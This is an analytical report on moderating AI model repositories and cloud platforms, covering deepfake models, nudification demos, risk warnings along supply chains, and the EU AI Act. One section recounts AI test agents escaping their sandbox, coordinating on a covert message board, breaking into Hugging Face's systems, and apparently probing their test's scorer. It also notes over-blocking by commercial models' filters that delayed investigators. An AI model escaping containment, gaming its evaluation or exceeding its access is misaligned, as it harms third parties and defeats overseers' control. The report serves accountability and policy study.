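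One anonymous user objected to the GPT-4chan decision, arguing that "a model is a tool". The same model could help researchers detect hate speech or help a harasser produce it. Staff can't tell how a model will be used by inspecting its weights, because that depends on the people who download it.

Moderators could judge a model by the use its uploader intended, by misuse that has already happened, or by the misuse its abilities make likely. Gorwa and Veale consider intention the easiest to judge, since the model's name and description often reveal it. To learn about actual misuse, staff would have to monitor how the model is used elsewhere or assess evidence others send them. Predicting misuse takes expertise that a small company may not have.

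Hugging Face now requires uploaders to take appropriate steps to minimise the risk that others could use their content to generate child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material. The rule appears in an August 2026 version recorded in *Hugging Face Content Policy* by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms. It covers what a model could do, whatever its uploader intended, so uploaders have to predict some misuse themselves. But people who deliberately upload models that can generate such material are the least likely to comply.

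Gorwa and Veale suggest that repositories publish complaint templates, which they call evidence packs. A template would specify what a complainant must submit to show that a model can cause a certain harm or that someone has already misused it. A complaint about a photograph usually doesn't need such preparation because the moderator can look at it.

### Licences and access gates

Hugging Face has also used the licences developers attach to their models as a standard for moderation. In August 2023 it removed a model that imitated the singing voice of Xi Jinping, China's leader. Staff cited the licence of the underlying software, which prohibited religious and political uses. Hugging Face at first redacted the removal request. After the press took an interest, it released more of the record and claimed that the rightsholder had made the request, but Gorwa and Veale could not establish whether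 there had been official pressure.

China made a similar request to GitHub in 2021, based on Chinese law, and GitHub apparently refused to remove the projects worldwide. Gorwa and Veale are sceptical of Hugging Face's approach because anyone can write a licence, and a clause against politics could make legitimate satire a violation.

Repositories often prefer to make a model harder to reach rather than remove it. Hugging Face switches off demos and lets uploaders require people to accept a licence and share their contact details before downloading. It let people download Llama 2 only if their email addresses were on a list from Meta, the model's developer. Civitai requires an account to view sexual material. In 2018 GitHub appears to have limited a popular face-swapping program to logged-in users, and it seems to have dropped the restriction the next year.

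These measures deter casually curious people more than determined users. When Gorwa and Veale did their research, repositories did not verify the contact details people gave, so the two researchers suggest that asking for them may amount to "friction theatre". Somebody with legitimate access can also pass the model on. Meta at first restricted its original LLaMA model to researchers, but copies soon appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network that no single company controls.

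GitHub had faced the same problem with hacking tools, which security professionals use to find weaknesses before criminals do. In 2021 it removed code showing how to exploit flaws in Microsoft Exchange, an email server. Researchers normally publish such code once a fix is available, and the removal angered many of them, partly because Microsoft owns GitHub. After consulting its users, GitHub adopted a narrow rule aimed at the use of its servers to deliver malware during an active attack.

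A platform can also remove too much. In October 2020 the US record industry's trade association demanded that GitHub remove youtube-dl, a program for downloading online videos. GitHub complied, then restored the program after a public outcry and fresh legal advice. It also set up a $1 million fund to help developers contest similar demands. Smaller repositories may find it cheaper to remove whatever anyone complains about, particularly since EU law can make a host liable for illegal content that it knows about and fails to take down quickly.

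### Models that imitate real people

Civitai opened in late 2022 as a place to share customised image generators, with almost no moderation. Its staff admitted they had copied the terms of service from a standard text and that none of them were lawyers. In mid-2023 Civitai prohibited sexual images of real people. It began to scan uploaded images with Amazon's image-recognition software, and promised that a human moderator would review new images from any model marked as representing a real person or a minor. But Gorwa and Veale found that this review seemed to depend on the uploader choosing to mark the model.

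About two years later, Hawkins and colleagues used Civitai's API to collect every model variant tagged "Celebrity". They had found that this tag almost always meant photorealistic images of an identifiable person. The search returned almost 35,000 variants, which had been downloaded about 15 million times since November 2022. The subjects ranged from global celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers.

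Hawkins and colleagues then examined variants of two popular image generators, Stable Diffusion and Flux, on both Civitai and Hugging Face. They left out models with few downloads and labelled the remaining 15,349 by hand from their names and descriptions. Among roughly 2,000 that imitated real people, 96% depicted women. They generated no images, to avoid producing deepfakes themselves. They inferred sexual purposes from words in the tags and descriptions, so they could miss a model with an innocent description, and some of the 35,000 may serve only for fan art. They also couldn't count models shared privately.

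Most of the deepfake variants were LoRAs, small add-on files that adjust an existing model without retraining all of it. A user can make one with as few as 20 pictures of a person, a powerful home computer and about 15 minutes.

Civitai later committed to removing every model of an identifiable person. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators*, this would include all 35,000 models in the study. The commitment went well beyond Civitai's earlier ban on sexual images because it applied regardless of how people used the models. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* attributes Civitai's ban to pressure from payment processors, so the study was probably not the main reason for it.

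404 Media also found that users had moved more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face. Hugging Face's policy already prohibited sexual content made without the consent of the people it depicts. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* describes dozens of models there for making pornographic images of female celebrities. Many of the models had explicit file names. Hugging Face removed some, but not all, of the models that Transformer's journalist reported. An explicit file name is a very clear sign of a model's intended use, so these cases suggest that Hugging Face was not looking very hard for violations.

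### Demos on Hugging Face

In *Unmoderated by Design*, a report for the non-profit AI Forensics, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) examined Hugging Face's browser demos, called Spaces, in three ways.

On 25 June 2026, researchers collected the most-liked Spaces for 14 kinds of task, up to 100 for each. They had a language model read the source code of the nearly 500 Spaces that produced images or video. Only 3% had code to check the output for explicit material, and none checked the user's prompt or photograph. This method finds only safeguards in a Space's own code, so it would miss any built into the model itself.

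So they also tested nine models behind prominent image-editing Spaces. They gave each model an AI-generated picture of a woman and asked it to show her topless. Seven produced the image. The sample is small, but the researchers did not try to bypass any safeguards.

Finally, Bouchaud and Semenzin published their own image-editing Spaces and recorded the requests for a week. Users received only an error message. After removing duplicates, the researchers had 1,081 requests in 33 languages. They used an AI model to classify the requests and spot-checked the results. Of all the requests, 73% were sexual. Of the sexual requests, 83% were to undress or sexualise a person in the user's picture, nearly always a woman, and 6.7% targeted a minor.

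It is doubtful that 73% is a minimum, though Bouchaud and Semenzin consider it one because they had not advertised their Spaces for sexual use. To protect users' privacy, they recorded no accounts or addresses, so they can't tell how many people sent the requests, and someone who got an error message may have tried again in different words. The figure also covers only their own Spaces during one week. Even so, about 50 requests in a week for sexual images of minors is alarming for a tool that nobody advertised for that purpose.

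Officials responded to the findings within days. France's high commissioner for children referred them to the European Commission, the French police's online reporting service and the media regulator, according to *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026). In a letter from the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026), Senator Margaret Hassan asked Hugging Face how it reviewed Spaces before publication and how many it had removed. She cited the company's reported response that there was a "gap" in developers' use of safeguards, but that it was not technically possible to filter prompts or scan outputs across the whole platform. The EU has since banned AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images, effective 2 December 2026, according to a Romanian news report, *Regulamentul UE privind inteligența artificială interzice aplicațiile de „nudificare” neconsensuală*.

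Hugging Face's response has some merit, because the creators of Spaces write their own code and the platform can't assume that every Space handles prompts the same way. But a platform can test a tool without filtering everything people type into it. In *Automated Detection of NCII Capability*, Bouchaud and Faddoul (2026) describe a system that tests whether a Space can produce non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). It sends the Space a test picture, then checks whether the result is sexual and whether the face still matches the original. They ran it on Hugging Face in August and found several Spaces that could undress the person in a picture.

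Of the 55 image-editing Spaces that Hugging Face listed as most "trending", 83% used Gradio, a toolkit that normally lets other programs run the demo automatically. Bouchaud and Faddoul acknowledge that their system can't reach every Space. It also misses fake images of celebrities that a model makes without a source photograph, and it depends on a somewhat arbitrary threshold for deciding when two faces match. Still, like the test with paired CVs suggested earlier, it doesn't require anyone to read users' data.

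### After removal

Removing a model from a repository stops new downloads from that page but doesn't affect existing copies. When Civitai tightened its rules in 2023, one user described spending an hour downloading every celebrity model on their favourites list in case the site deleted them. A warning or a ban may prompt a rush of downloads like this just before it takes effect. In April 2024 Civitai launched a storage feature, Vault, and advertised that users could keep access to a model there even after it was deleted from the site.

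Removed models also reappear. In 2019 the creator of DeepNude, a program that generated fake nude pictures of women, withdrew it after a public outcry. Other people reconstructed the model and published it on GitHub. GitHub disabled those projects, but Gorwa and Veale found several copies there in autumn 2023.

A repository can block exact copies of files it has removed by comparing digital fingerprints, which are short codes computed from each file. This does not stop modified versions, because even a slight change to a file produces a different fingerprint. A user may also find it easier to train a new LoRA, which takes about 15 minutes, than to look for the old one. Other distributors are available too, including Shoggoth, which uses a peer-to-peer network so that nobody can moderate it.

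If Hugging Face's staff spent ten minutes reviewing each of the 2,500 daily uploads implied by Ali and Case's sample, the work would take over 50 people. Civitai reportedly had fewer than ten employees in 2023, when it already hosted tens of thousands of models. Software could search names and descriptions for suspicious words and flag those uploads for a reviewer, as Gorwa and Veale recommend. This would have caught the explicit file names that Transformer found, but it would do little to catch uploaders who used code names.

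Public records show only some of what repositories remove. Hugging Face keeps a public list of requests from governments and companies, which contained ten as of November 2023, but a second model of Xi's singing voice disappeared without any published request. GitHub publishes the full text of the requests it receives. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online services to publish data on their moderation at least once a year. The first reports in a common format were due in February 2026, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026). These reports can show how many items a company removed, but not how many harmful ones it missed.

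Download counts are also a poor measure of harm. In 2023 Hugging Face's most popular models each showed 40 to 60 million downloads a month, although the whole site received only about 18 million visits. Gorwa and Veale could not determine what the counter measured, but suggest that it may include automatic requests from software, in which case one busy company could account for thousands of downloads. The count can also greatly understate use, because one person can download a model once and generate images with it for years, or offer it to thousands of others through a website. The 108 downloads of the malware that Ali and Case found could mean 108 infected computers or, if most came from automatic scanners, hardly any.

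## How risk information passes through a platform

When a platform removes a faulty model from its catalogue, someone still has to tell the people already using it what is wrong. Risk information can travel in three directions. Developers send warnings downstream to users about flaws, updates or withdrawals. Users send reports upstream to developers, usually after an incident. Platform staff share information sideways when they see a threat and tell other platforms, other companies or the authorities.

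### What a useful warning contains

The developer normally starts a downstream warning, because it knows when it has changed the model. A platform can also start one if its own tests find a fault. Schnurr proposes that suppliers pass on newly identified risks, performance limits, security vulnerabilities and patches, and that anything they publish should state which versions it covers. The version may be the most useful detail for firm S in the recruitment example, since S can quickly compare it with its own settings. Downstream warnings don't get through when the developer doesn't know who its users are, or when the person who pays the bill receives the warning but doesn't pass it to the engineer who maintains the tool.

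Upstream reports start with whoever notices a problem, such as employer D or firm S. The developer needs to know what happened, when, and with which version and settings, and ideally needs an example that reproduces the problem. In recruitment, the obvious examples are real people's job applications, which S may have no right to pass on. A platform's monitoring can also produce upstream reports, such as the classifier metrics in AWS's June guide. These metrics could show the developer that misuse of one version had risen, but probably not why.

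Messages between platforms are most useful when they contain something the recipient can search for in its own records, such as an account name, a network address or a stolen password. With such details, several clouds could recognise an abuser who splits harmful requests between them. These are also the details companies least like to share, because they may identify a customer, reveal a weakness to a competitor or amount to admitting a break-in.

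*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, published in July 2026, gives three reasons why knowledge of a risk fails to reach the organisation that finally uses an AI system. Companies may keep it confidential for commercial reasons, the company that created the risk may be unaware of it, or the risk may come from a combination of several companies' technologies and appear only in use. According to the paper, nobody can therefore sensibly hold one company responsible for the whole. A platform could help with confidentiality by passing on a warning without naming the customer who reported the fault, though it cannot pass on a warning about a risk nobody has noticed. It could also test combinations, since it runs the developer's model and receives the customer's instructions.

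### The accountability horizon

Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, use the term "accountability horizon" for the point in a supply chain beyond which a company cannot see. A company generally knows the firms it deals with directly and may know whom those firms deal with, but it often knows nothing beyond these two steps. In the recruitment example, employer D buys from S, S buys from platform P, and P gets the model from developer M. M is three steps from D, so the employer whose shortlists look wrong and the developer that could correct the model may never have heard of each other.

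A company may know which companies come directly before and after it in the supply chain without having the information they hold. The model's developer knows how it was trained, and the company using it knows how it is used. Cobbe and colleagues conclude that often nobody knows enough about both to assess the risk reliably. A biased model passes its bias to every application built on it, and the firms that built those applications may discover this only when something behaves unexpectedly. Even then, they may struggle to work out where in the chain the problem began.

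Companies steer a language model with a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives along with the user's text. Several companies in a chain can each add instructions, but according to *Position is Power*, a 2025 study of bias in language models, each can see only its own. If M instructs the model to favour concise answers and S instructs it to reward uninterrupted experience, the two instructions together might produce a ranking that neither company intended. S's report to M would then lack half of what M needs to reproduce the fault.

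The horizon makes record-keeping harder too. A company that doesn't know who might later ask it for an explanation will struggle to decide which records to keep and in what form. Cobbe and colleagues suggest know-your-customer checks (verifying who a customer is before or while serving it) and monitoring for misuse, but note that these extend a company's view by only one or two steps. Tracking how data moves between companies and legally requiring disclosure of who supplies whom might reveal more, though Cobbe and colleagues don't expect any of these measures to be easy.

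P can see no further along the chain than anyone else, and it still can't see D, but it has more neighbours. A very large cloud company may also appear at several points in the same chain. Cobbe and colleagues give the example of a company that provides the servers behind one AI service, sells another AI service to a rival cloud, and hosts the finished application. Such a company might be able to trace connections that nobody else can, provided its departments share what they know. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) notes that researchers have documented relatively few of the relationships between the organisations involved, so it is hard to say how often real chains look like this.

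### Direct and chain-based flows

Schnurr compares two ways to get information to a firm like S. In a direct (bilateral) arrangement, every supplier deals with S separately, so M would tell S about the model and P would tell S about the hosting. In a chain-based (sequential) arrangement, information follows the contracts, so M tells P, and P passes on what S needs.

Direct contact avoids the delays and distortions of an intermediary. But S can't reach an agreement with a supplier it can't identify, or with one that doesn't know S is using its product. The difficulty grows with AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence, often by using other software. Schnurr imagines an agent that analyses job applications with several models and data sources. A firm that relied on direct contact would have to find every supplier behind the agent and sign a separate agreement with each.

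He therefore prefers the chain-based arrangement, because it needs fewer relationships, uses what each company knows about its own suppliers, and adapts when a supplier changes. Companies that already do business together also have a commercial reason to cooperate. Since a platform has contracts on both sides, this arrangement gives it a central role in passing on information.

It also makes S dependent on contracts it has never seen. If S asks P how M tested the new version, P can answer only if M has agreed to answer P. Whether Article 25(4) of the AI Act requires any of this is a separate legal question, but Schnurr observes that companies are largely left to work out agreements further up the chain themselves. Some connections involve no negotiated contract. An agent may use a search engine or another web service while working, and the company behind that service may never learn that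 it contributed to a hiring decision.

Schnurr also concedes that voluntary cooperation may break down after a serious incident. A contract that works well for routine updates is less reassuring if a supplier stops answering questions when honest answers might expose it to a lawsuit.

### How many links a platform saves

Suppose a platform hosts models from 20 developers and has 5,000 customers. If every customer used models from every developer, direct communication between them would require 20 × 5,000 = 100,000 links. Communicating through the platform would require 20 + 5,000 = 5,020 links, about a twentieth as many.

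The actual reduction in links would be smaller because few customers use everything in a catalogue. If the average customer uses models from two developers, only 10,000 direct links are needed, and P roughly halves that number. A better reason to use P is that its 5,020 links already exist, whereas developers would have to create many of the direct links.

Adding platforms can offset the reduction in links. If every developer and every customer dealt with three platforms, there would be 3 × 5,020 = 15,060 links. With 20 such platforms there would be 100,400, slightly more than with no platforms. That is an extreme case, and if each customer used one of three platforms while all 20 developers sold through all three, there would be only 60 + 5,000 = 5,060 links.

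Although the total in that last case is low, each platform can reach only its own customers. If P has half of the customers, the other 2,500 firms will not hear about a fault that P discovers unless P tells the developer or the other platforms. Connecting every platform to every other takes three links for three platforms and 45 for ten. These are few links to maintain compared with thousands of customer accounts, but they connect competitors.

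Sending everything through one company also means that a single failure affects everyone. Suppose M has to warn the 40 firms that use the faulty version of its model. If M writes to each firm and each message has a 10% chance of not arriving, about 36 firms will get the warning, and at least some almost certainly will. If M tells only P, and there is a 10% chance that P fails to pass the message on, the average is still 36 firms, but one time in ten no firm gets the warning. M may not notice, because it can't tell firms that ignored the warning from firms that never received it.

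A second route makes this kind of failure much less likely. If M also publishes a notice that each firm has a 50% chance of seeing, a firm's risk of missing the warning falls from 10% to 5%. The chance that all 40 firms miss it becomes negligible, provided they check for notices independently. P could also confirm to M which customers it had contacted.

### Who asks, and who may know

Information can be pushed, meaning that the company holding it sends it without being asked, or pulled, meaning that the company needing it requests it. Schnurr takes this distinction from a white paper by Allison and colleagues for the Global Digital Foundation. M or P has to push news of a fault that S has no reason to suspect. But M can't anticipate every question about S's use of the model, such as how the model treats a career break in nursing, so S has to ask.

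Pushing requires a current list of recipients, which P has for billing. Pulling can overwhelm the company that must reply. If each of P's 5,000 customers sent one question a year, about 20 would arrive every working day. Schnurr worries that broad or speculative requests would delay the legitimate ones. P could answer the common questions once and publish the answers.

Schnurr matches the channel to the sensitivity of the information. General facts, such as a model's purpose and main functions, can be public. Two companies can share more sensitive or specific material, such as test results, privately under a confidentiality agreement. For the most sensitive material, including internal procedures and some security weaknesses, he suggests going through a regulator or a trusted third party. A private third party could check the information and assure S that the supplier had dealt with a risk,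 without revealing the details.

A hosting platform is well suited to publishing notices and forwarding private messages. It is a less obvious choice as a trusted third party, because a model developer might be giving a competitor information it considered too sensitive to share with a customer.

The parental-leave fault probably doesn't need a confidential channel, since knowing about it would hardly help an attacker, though M might prefer one anyway to avoid embarrassment. But if the model had an unpatched weakness that let strangers extract private data, M would have a good reason to keep the details private until a fix was available.

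### The parental-leave fault, from report to repair

After M releases the new version, D notices that few mothers reach its shortlists and asks S for an explanation. S runs the paired-CV test on 200 invented pairs, and the tool ranks the CV with parental leave lower in 150 of them. If leave made no difference, that number would be close to 100 and would rarely exceed 115. S then repeats the test with the previous version of M's model, and the gap disappears.

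S now knows that the new version is involved, although its own instructions may also contribute. It reports the problem to P, the company it has a contract with, and includes the version, the date, its instructions and the 200 pairs. The CVs are invented, so the report contains no applicant's data. P's support staff have to recognise that this is more than a complaint about quality and forward it to M. The report could easily get lost at this stage, because a ranking that seems slightly off doesn't look like an emergency.

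Once M has reproduced the fault, it drafts a warning that names the affected version, describes the effect and advises customers to return to the earlier version until a corrected one is ready. P can't be sure which of the 40 firms rank people, so it sends the warning to all of them. Each firm then has to tell its own clients. D and the other employers still have to decide what to do about applicants they have already rejected.

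The information changes hands six times on its way from D up to M and back down to the other employers. If each handover takes three working days, the warning takes 18 working days to arrive, plus the time M needs to investigate. P could save six of those days by sending a provisional warning as soon as it received S's test results. But if S were wrong, P would have damaged the reputation of M, a supplier it also competes with, and M might doubt that the mistake was innocent.

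The warning also has to reach people who get the model through other platforms. If M sells the same version through a second cloud, P can't contact that cloud's customers, so M has to ask the second cloud to warn them. If M has also published the weights in a repository, the repository can put a notice on the model's page and write to people who downloaded the model with an account or uploaded a version they had labelled as based on it. People who got a copy from a friend will have to learn of the warning some other way.

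### Who knew what in the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several AI models, agents running on two of them escaped their isolated test environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. The published accounts show fairly precisely who knew what and when. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes the breach as the company first understood it, and OpenAI published a technical report in August.

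| Date in 2026 | Who acted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents | They compromised parts of Hugging Face's live systems. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face | It disclosed an intrusion that it had detected earlier that week. It attributed the attack to AI agents but did not know which model they used. |
| 17 July | OpenAI | It contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the intrusion affected its own data. |
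| 19 July | OpenAI | A security alert flagged unusual activity on its own systems. Staff saw no connection with Hugging Face. |
| 20 July | Both companies | OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials in files its agents had used. The two companies compared details and connected their investigations. |
| 21 July | OpenAI | It publicly disclosed that its models were involved. |
| 26 August | OpenAI, and researchers from METR and Redwood Research | They published separate reports. |

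Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates the first contact to 16 July, a day earlier than OpenAI does. By either account, the two companies were in touch about the breach for at least three days before they realised OpenAI's agents were responsible.

Each company held a different part of the evidence. Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events, enough to reconstruct what the agents did, but it couldn't tell whether the agents ran on a company's hosted model or an open-weight one. OpenAI had the agents' reasoning and the messages they exchanged, but its staff did not yet know that these records concerned Hugging Face. When OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face, it asked a question that any worried customer would ask.

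A few specific details linked the two investigations. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials that OpenAI found. It had also found the name of an OpenAI server, and an account at a third company that the agents had used to store files. None of these details appeared in Hugging Face's public disclosure, which described the attack only in general terms. Publishing them might have helped OpenAI recognise its own agents sooner, but it would also have shown an unknown attacker how much Hugging Face had found. A private message would have avoided that risk, but Hugging Face didn't know which developer to contact. Proposals for a shared incident hub are partly a response to this problem.

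OpenAI also failed to pass information along internally. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and getting internet access that it should not have had. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the people in charge of the response to a related incident on 5 July did not know about the board or what the agents' communication meant. On 27 June, a monitoring tool had raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to the hacking test but advised that there was no need to stop it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported these as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on, and OpenAI concedes that some could have prompted an earlier response.

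A large cloud company could have the same problem. Its abuse team may know that an account is suspicious, its billing team may know who pays for it, and its model testers may know about a weakness the account is exploiting. OpenAI's experience is a good reason to be careful about treating a company as a single observer, as people tend to do when they argue about what a platform can see.

Public channels quickly repeated what Hugging Face had disclosed but could not supply what it didn't know. OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026), an entry in a public AI incident monitor, appeared on 20 July with an AI-written summary. It described the breach and classified it as a harm caused by an AI system, but did not name a developer. Hugging Face had also reported the intrusion to law enforcement. After OpenAI came forward, The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach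 of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had meant no harm.

### What outside investigators added

OpenAI also brought in outsiders from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. This arrangement resembles Schnurr's trusted third party. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices, with access to about 1,300 records of individual agents and more than 70,000 messages and files. The researchers found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board and that about 700 of those took part in the attack.

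The investigation changed the explanation of the breach. In late July Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been looking in Hugging Face's datasets for answers to their test. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked. OpenAI's summary of the same day puts more emphasis on the search for answers, although it also describes agents that already had the right answer and kept going because they misunderstood the scoring. Six weeks after the attack, the accounts agreed on what had happened but still differed somewhat on why the agents had done it.

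The chronology of detection and disclosure comes from what the two companies published themselves. The outside report can't confirm it because OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs were outside its scope. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though Wijk and colleagues state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they say otherwise. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

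The investigators also admit that they knew their report might discourage AI developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their findings, but investigators with a legal right to enter would have less reason for this concern because they wouldn't need the company's permission to return.

According to The Decoder, METR has since said that a full account of such an incident should cover, among other things, which models were involved, what safeguards were active, whether the agents tried to deceive people, what caused the behaviour, and whether the developer's remedies would address that cause. METR accepts that answering all this could take weeks or months and that a narrower early investigation could establish basic facts sooner. Hugging Face's disclosure and the August reports were 41 days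 apart. A platform's customers can't wait that long to learn whether they need to change their passwords, so Hugging Face was right to recommend in its first disclosure that users replace their access tokens, before it knew who had attacked it.

### Warnings to suppliers

The same events produced a clearer success when OpenAI reported a flaw in Artifactory, JFrog's program for supplying software packages. OpenAI's test environment used Artifactory, and OpenAI told JFrog about the flaw on 6 July after finding that agents had exploited it. The two companies later worked together to reproduce the problems OpenAI had found and to check the fixes. Willison (2026) pointed out in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* that the release notes for an updated version of Artifactory credit OpenAI with reporting eight vulnerabilities.

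One customer's report to JFrog thus led to a set of fixes for every customer. Each vulnerability has a CVE number, a public identifier that anyone running the software can use to check whether the flaw affects their version. In this case JFrog was selling software, not hosting other companies' AI models, so the example shows what a platform could do with a good report but isn't evidence that platforms do this now.

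An AI fault may also be harder to report in this way. A supplier can usually reproduce a demonstrated flaw in ordinary software exactly, but the parental-leave fault shows up only across many CVs, and M could reply that S's instructions caused it. The early report to JFrog also did not prevent the breach. OpenAI resumed its tests on 7 July, and the agents soon found a different flaw in the same program.

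Hugging Face also said it was reporting a problem upstream, to the companies whose commercial AI models had refused to help it analyse the attack. When its staff submitted the attack records, the models' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that they could run on their own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials from leaving the company. The honest security firm whose prompts keep triggering a misuse classifier has the same problem, but here the mistaken block delayed the response to a real attack. A platform that knows its customers could arrange exceptions for their security teams before an emergency, when there is still time to check who they are.

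OpenAI's investigators also found traces of the agents at other companies. At Modal, a cloud platform, the agents had taken over a customer's application. Modal confirmed that nobody had compromised the platform itself. OpenAI calls another company only "Organization 1" and reports no sign of harm there beyond the misuse of one user's account. Leaving out the name spares that company some embarrassment, but its other customers would have to learn from Organization 1, rather than from the report, that the agents used a service they rely on.

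## Platforms under the EU AI Act

The AI Act assigns duties by role, and "hosting platform" is not one of the roles. Whether a platform has to warn anyone about a faulty model depends on its role for that product, which can differ between two entries in the same catalogue. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) divides companies in the AI value chain into model providers, fine-tuners, integrators and deployers, and also has no separate category for hosts.

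### When a platform is a model's provider

A company is the provider of a general-purpose AI model if it develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market "under its own name or trademark". Amazon is therefore the provider of its Nova models, and Google is the provider of Gemini. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, which summarises guidelines the Commission issued in July 2025, a model is placed on the market when it is first made available in the EU, "whether via APIs, downloads, cloud services" or other means.

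Under the Commission's guidelines, a cloud company probably doesn't become a model's provider just by being the first to offer it in the EU. In one of their examples, a company uploads a model it has developed to a repository hosted by somebody else, and the developer is the provider. A cloud catalogue that sells a model under its developer's name is in much the same position as the repository's host. However, if a developer has clearly excluded the EU market and another company, such as a platform, still builds the model into a system that it sells there, the Commission regards that other company as the model's provider. The guidelines don't bind the courts, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

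It is less clear whether a platform is a model's provider when it sells the model under its own brand. If the platform pays a developer to train the model, it has had the model developed and is the provider. If it only relabels an existing model, it meets only the half of the definition that covers marketing under its own name. The Act resolves this for high-risk systems but has no matching rule for models. Under the wording in activemind.legal's *Article 25*, a distributor, importer, deployer "or other third-party" that puts its name on a high-risk system already on the market becomes its provider.

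Modifying a model rarely makes a company its provider. Under the Commission's test, the modification must use more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Suppose M trained a model with 70 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight per token, or about 6.3 × 10²⁴ in total, so the threshold for a modification is about 2.1 × 10²⁴. If firm S fine-tunes the whole model on 100 million tokens of recruitment data, it uses about 4.2 × 10¹⁹ operations, roughly 50,000 times fewer than the threshold. The result is the same whether S does the work or P does it for S. A company that exceeds the threshold has to document only its own changes and the new training data.

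Curation doesn't appear in the definition at all. P can select, test and rank other companies' models without becoming their provider.

### How IONOS classifies itself

A platform can also be the provider of an AI *system*. According to recital 97 of the Act, a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system. The Act does not specify whether a cloud company's API, servers and filters are enough.

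IONOS, a German cloud company, sells access to other developers' open-weight models through a catalogue called AI Model Hub. In its *European Union AI Act*, as it stood in November 2026, IONOS names the developers as the providers of the models and itself as the provider of the AI system. It considers itself the system's provider because it runs the models on its own infrastructure and offers the service under its own name through its own API. It applies this classification to every model in the catalogue, whether or not it has modified the model.

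Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output as artificial in a form that software can read. Those whose systems were on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to comply. IONOS accepts this duty and was still building the marking tools in November. It accepts much less responsibility for information about the models. It links to each developer's documentation but does not check that it is complete. Customers who need logs for a high-risk system have to record their own requests and answers.

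Other platforms could reasonably disagree with IONOS. Microsoft labels most of its catalogue "Non-Microsoft Products", which suggests it wants to distance itself from those products, although a commercial label doesn't decide a legal role. The argument for calling a platform a system provider gets stronger as the platform adds components around the model, such as a content filter, document search or tools that let the model act. That could give a cautious platform a reason to add fewer of them, including safety features, but the marking duty alone is probably too small a burden to have much effect.

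### Distributors, importers and deployers

The Act's definitions of distributor and importer cover AI systems but not models, even though distributor seems the natural role for a catalogue. According to the definition reproduced in springlex's *Article 25 Responsibilities along the AI value chain*, a distributor is a company other than the provider or importer that "makes an AI system available on the Union market". An importer is a person or company in the EU that places on the market a system bearing the name of somebody outside the EU. It is odd that neither role covers a company that does what P does with M's model, because the Act's definition of "making available on the market" includes general-purpose models.

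The answer is different for ready-made agents. Suppose a start-up builds an agent that screens job applicants, and P lists it in its catalogue under the start-up's name. The agent is an AI system, so P is its distributor, or its importer if the start-up is outside the EU and P's European subsidiary places the agent on the market. Because recruitment is a high-risk use, Article 24 would require a distributor to check that the agent carries the CE marking, the maker's declaration that a product meets EU rules. P would have to stop selling the agent if it had reason to think the agent broke those rules. If the agent presented a risk, P would have to inform the provider and the authorities immediately.

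This duty is the closest the Act comes to requiring a platform to pass on warnings. P would have this duty for the finished agent but not for the model inside it, even if the fault was in the model and 40 other customers used the same model.

Under the Act, a deployer uses an AI system "under its authority". When a platform runs a developer's model to answer a customer's requests, the customer decides what the model is used for, so the platform is probably not the deployer of the customer's tool. The platform is a deployer of any AI system it uses for its own purposes, such as an automated reviewer that checks flagged prompts for abuse.

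### Input suppliers

The broadest category is in Article 25(4), which concerns high-risk systems only. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the amending act of July 2026, rewrote the first part of Article 25(4). The provider of a high-risk system must now have a written agreement with any third party that supplies "an AI system, AI model, tools, services, components, or processes" used in it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act.

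Article 25(4) applies to third parties that supply tools, services, components or processes for high-risk AI systems, which easily includes managed model services. Read literally, it also covers compute providers, since renting out chips is a service. Repositories are harder to classify because the uploader supplies the model and the repository only provides the download. The paragraph exempts suppliers who offer tools, services, processes or components to the public under a free and open-source licence, but the exemption excludes general-purpose AI models, so a developer that publishes the weights of such a model can't rely on it.

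| Role | Managed model service | Model repository | Compute provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider of a model | For its own models | For models it develops and publishes itself | No |
| Provider of an AI system | Disputed; IONOS accepts the role | For tools it offers under its own name | No |
| Distributor or importer | For other companies' finished systems | Possibly, for demo apps | No |
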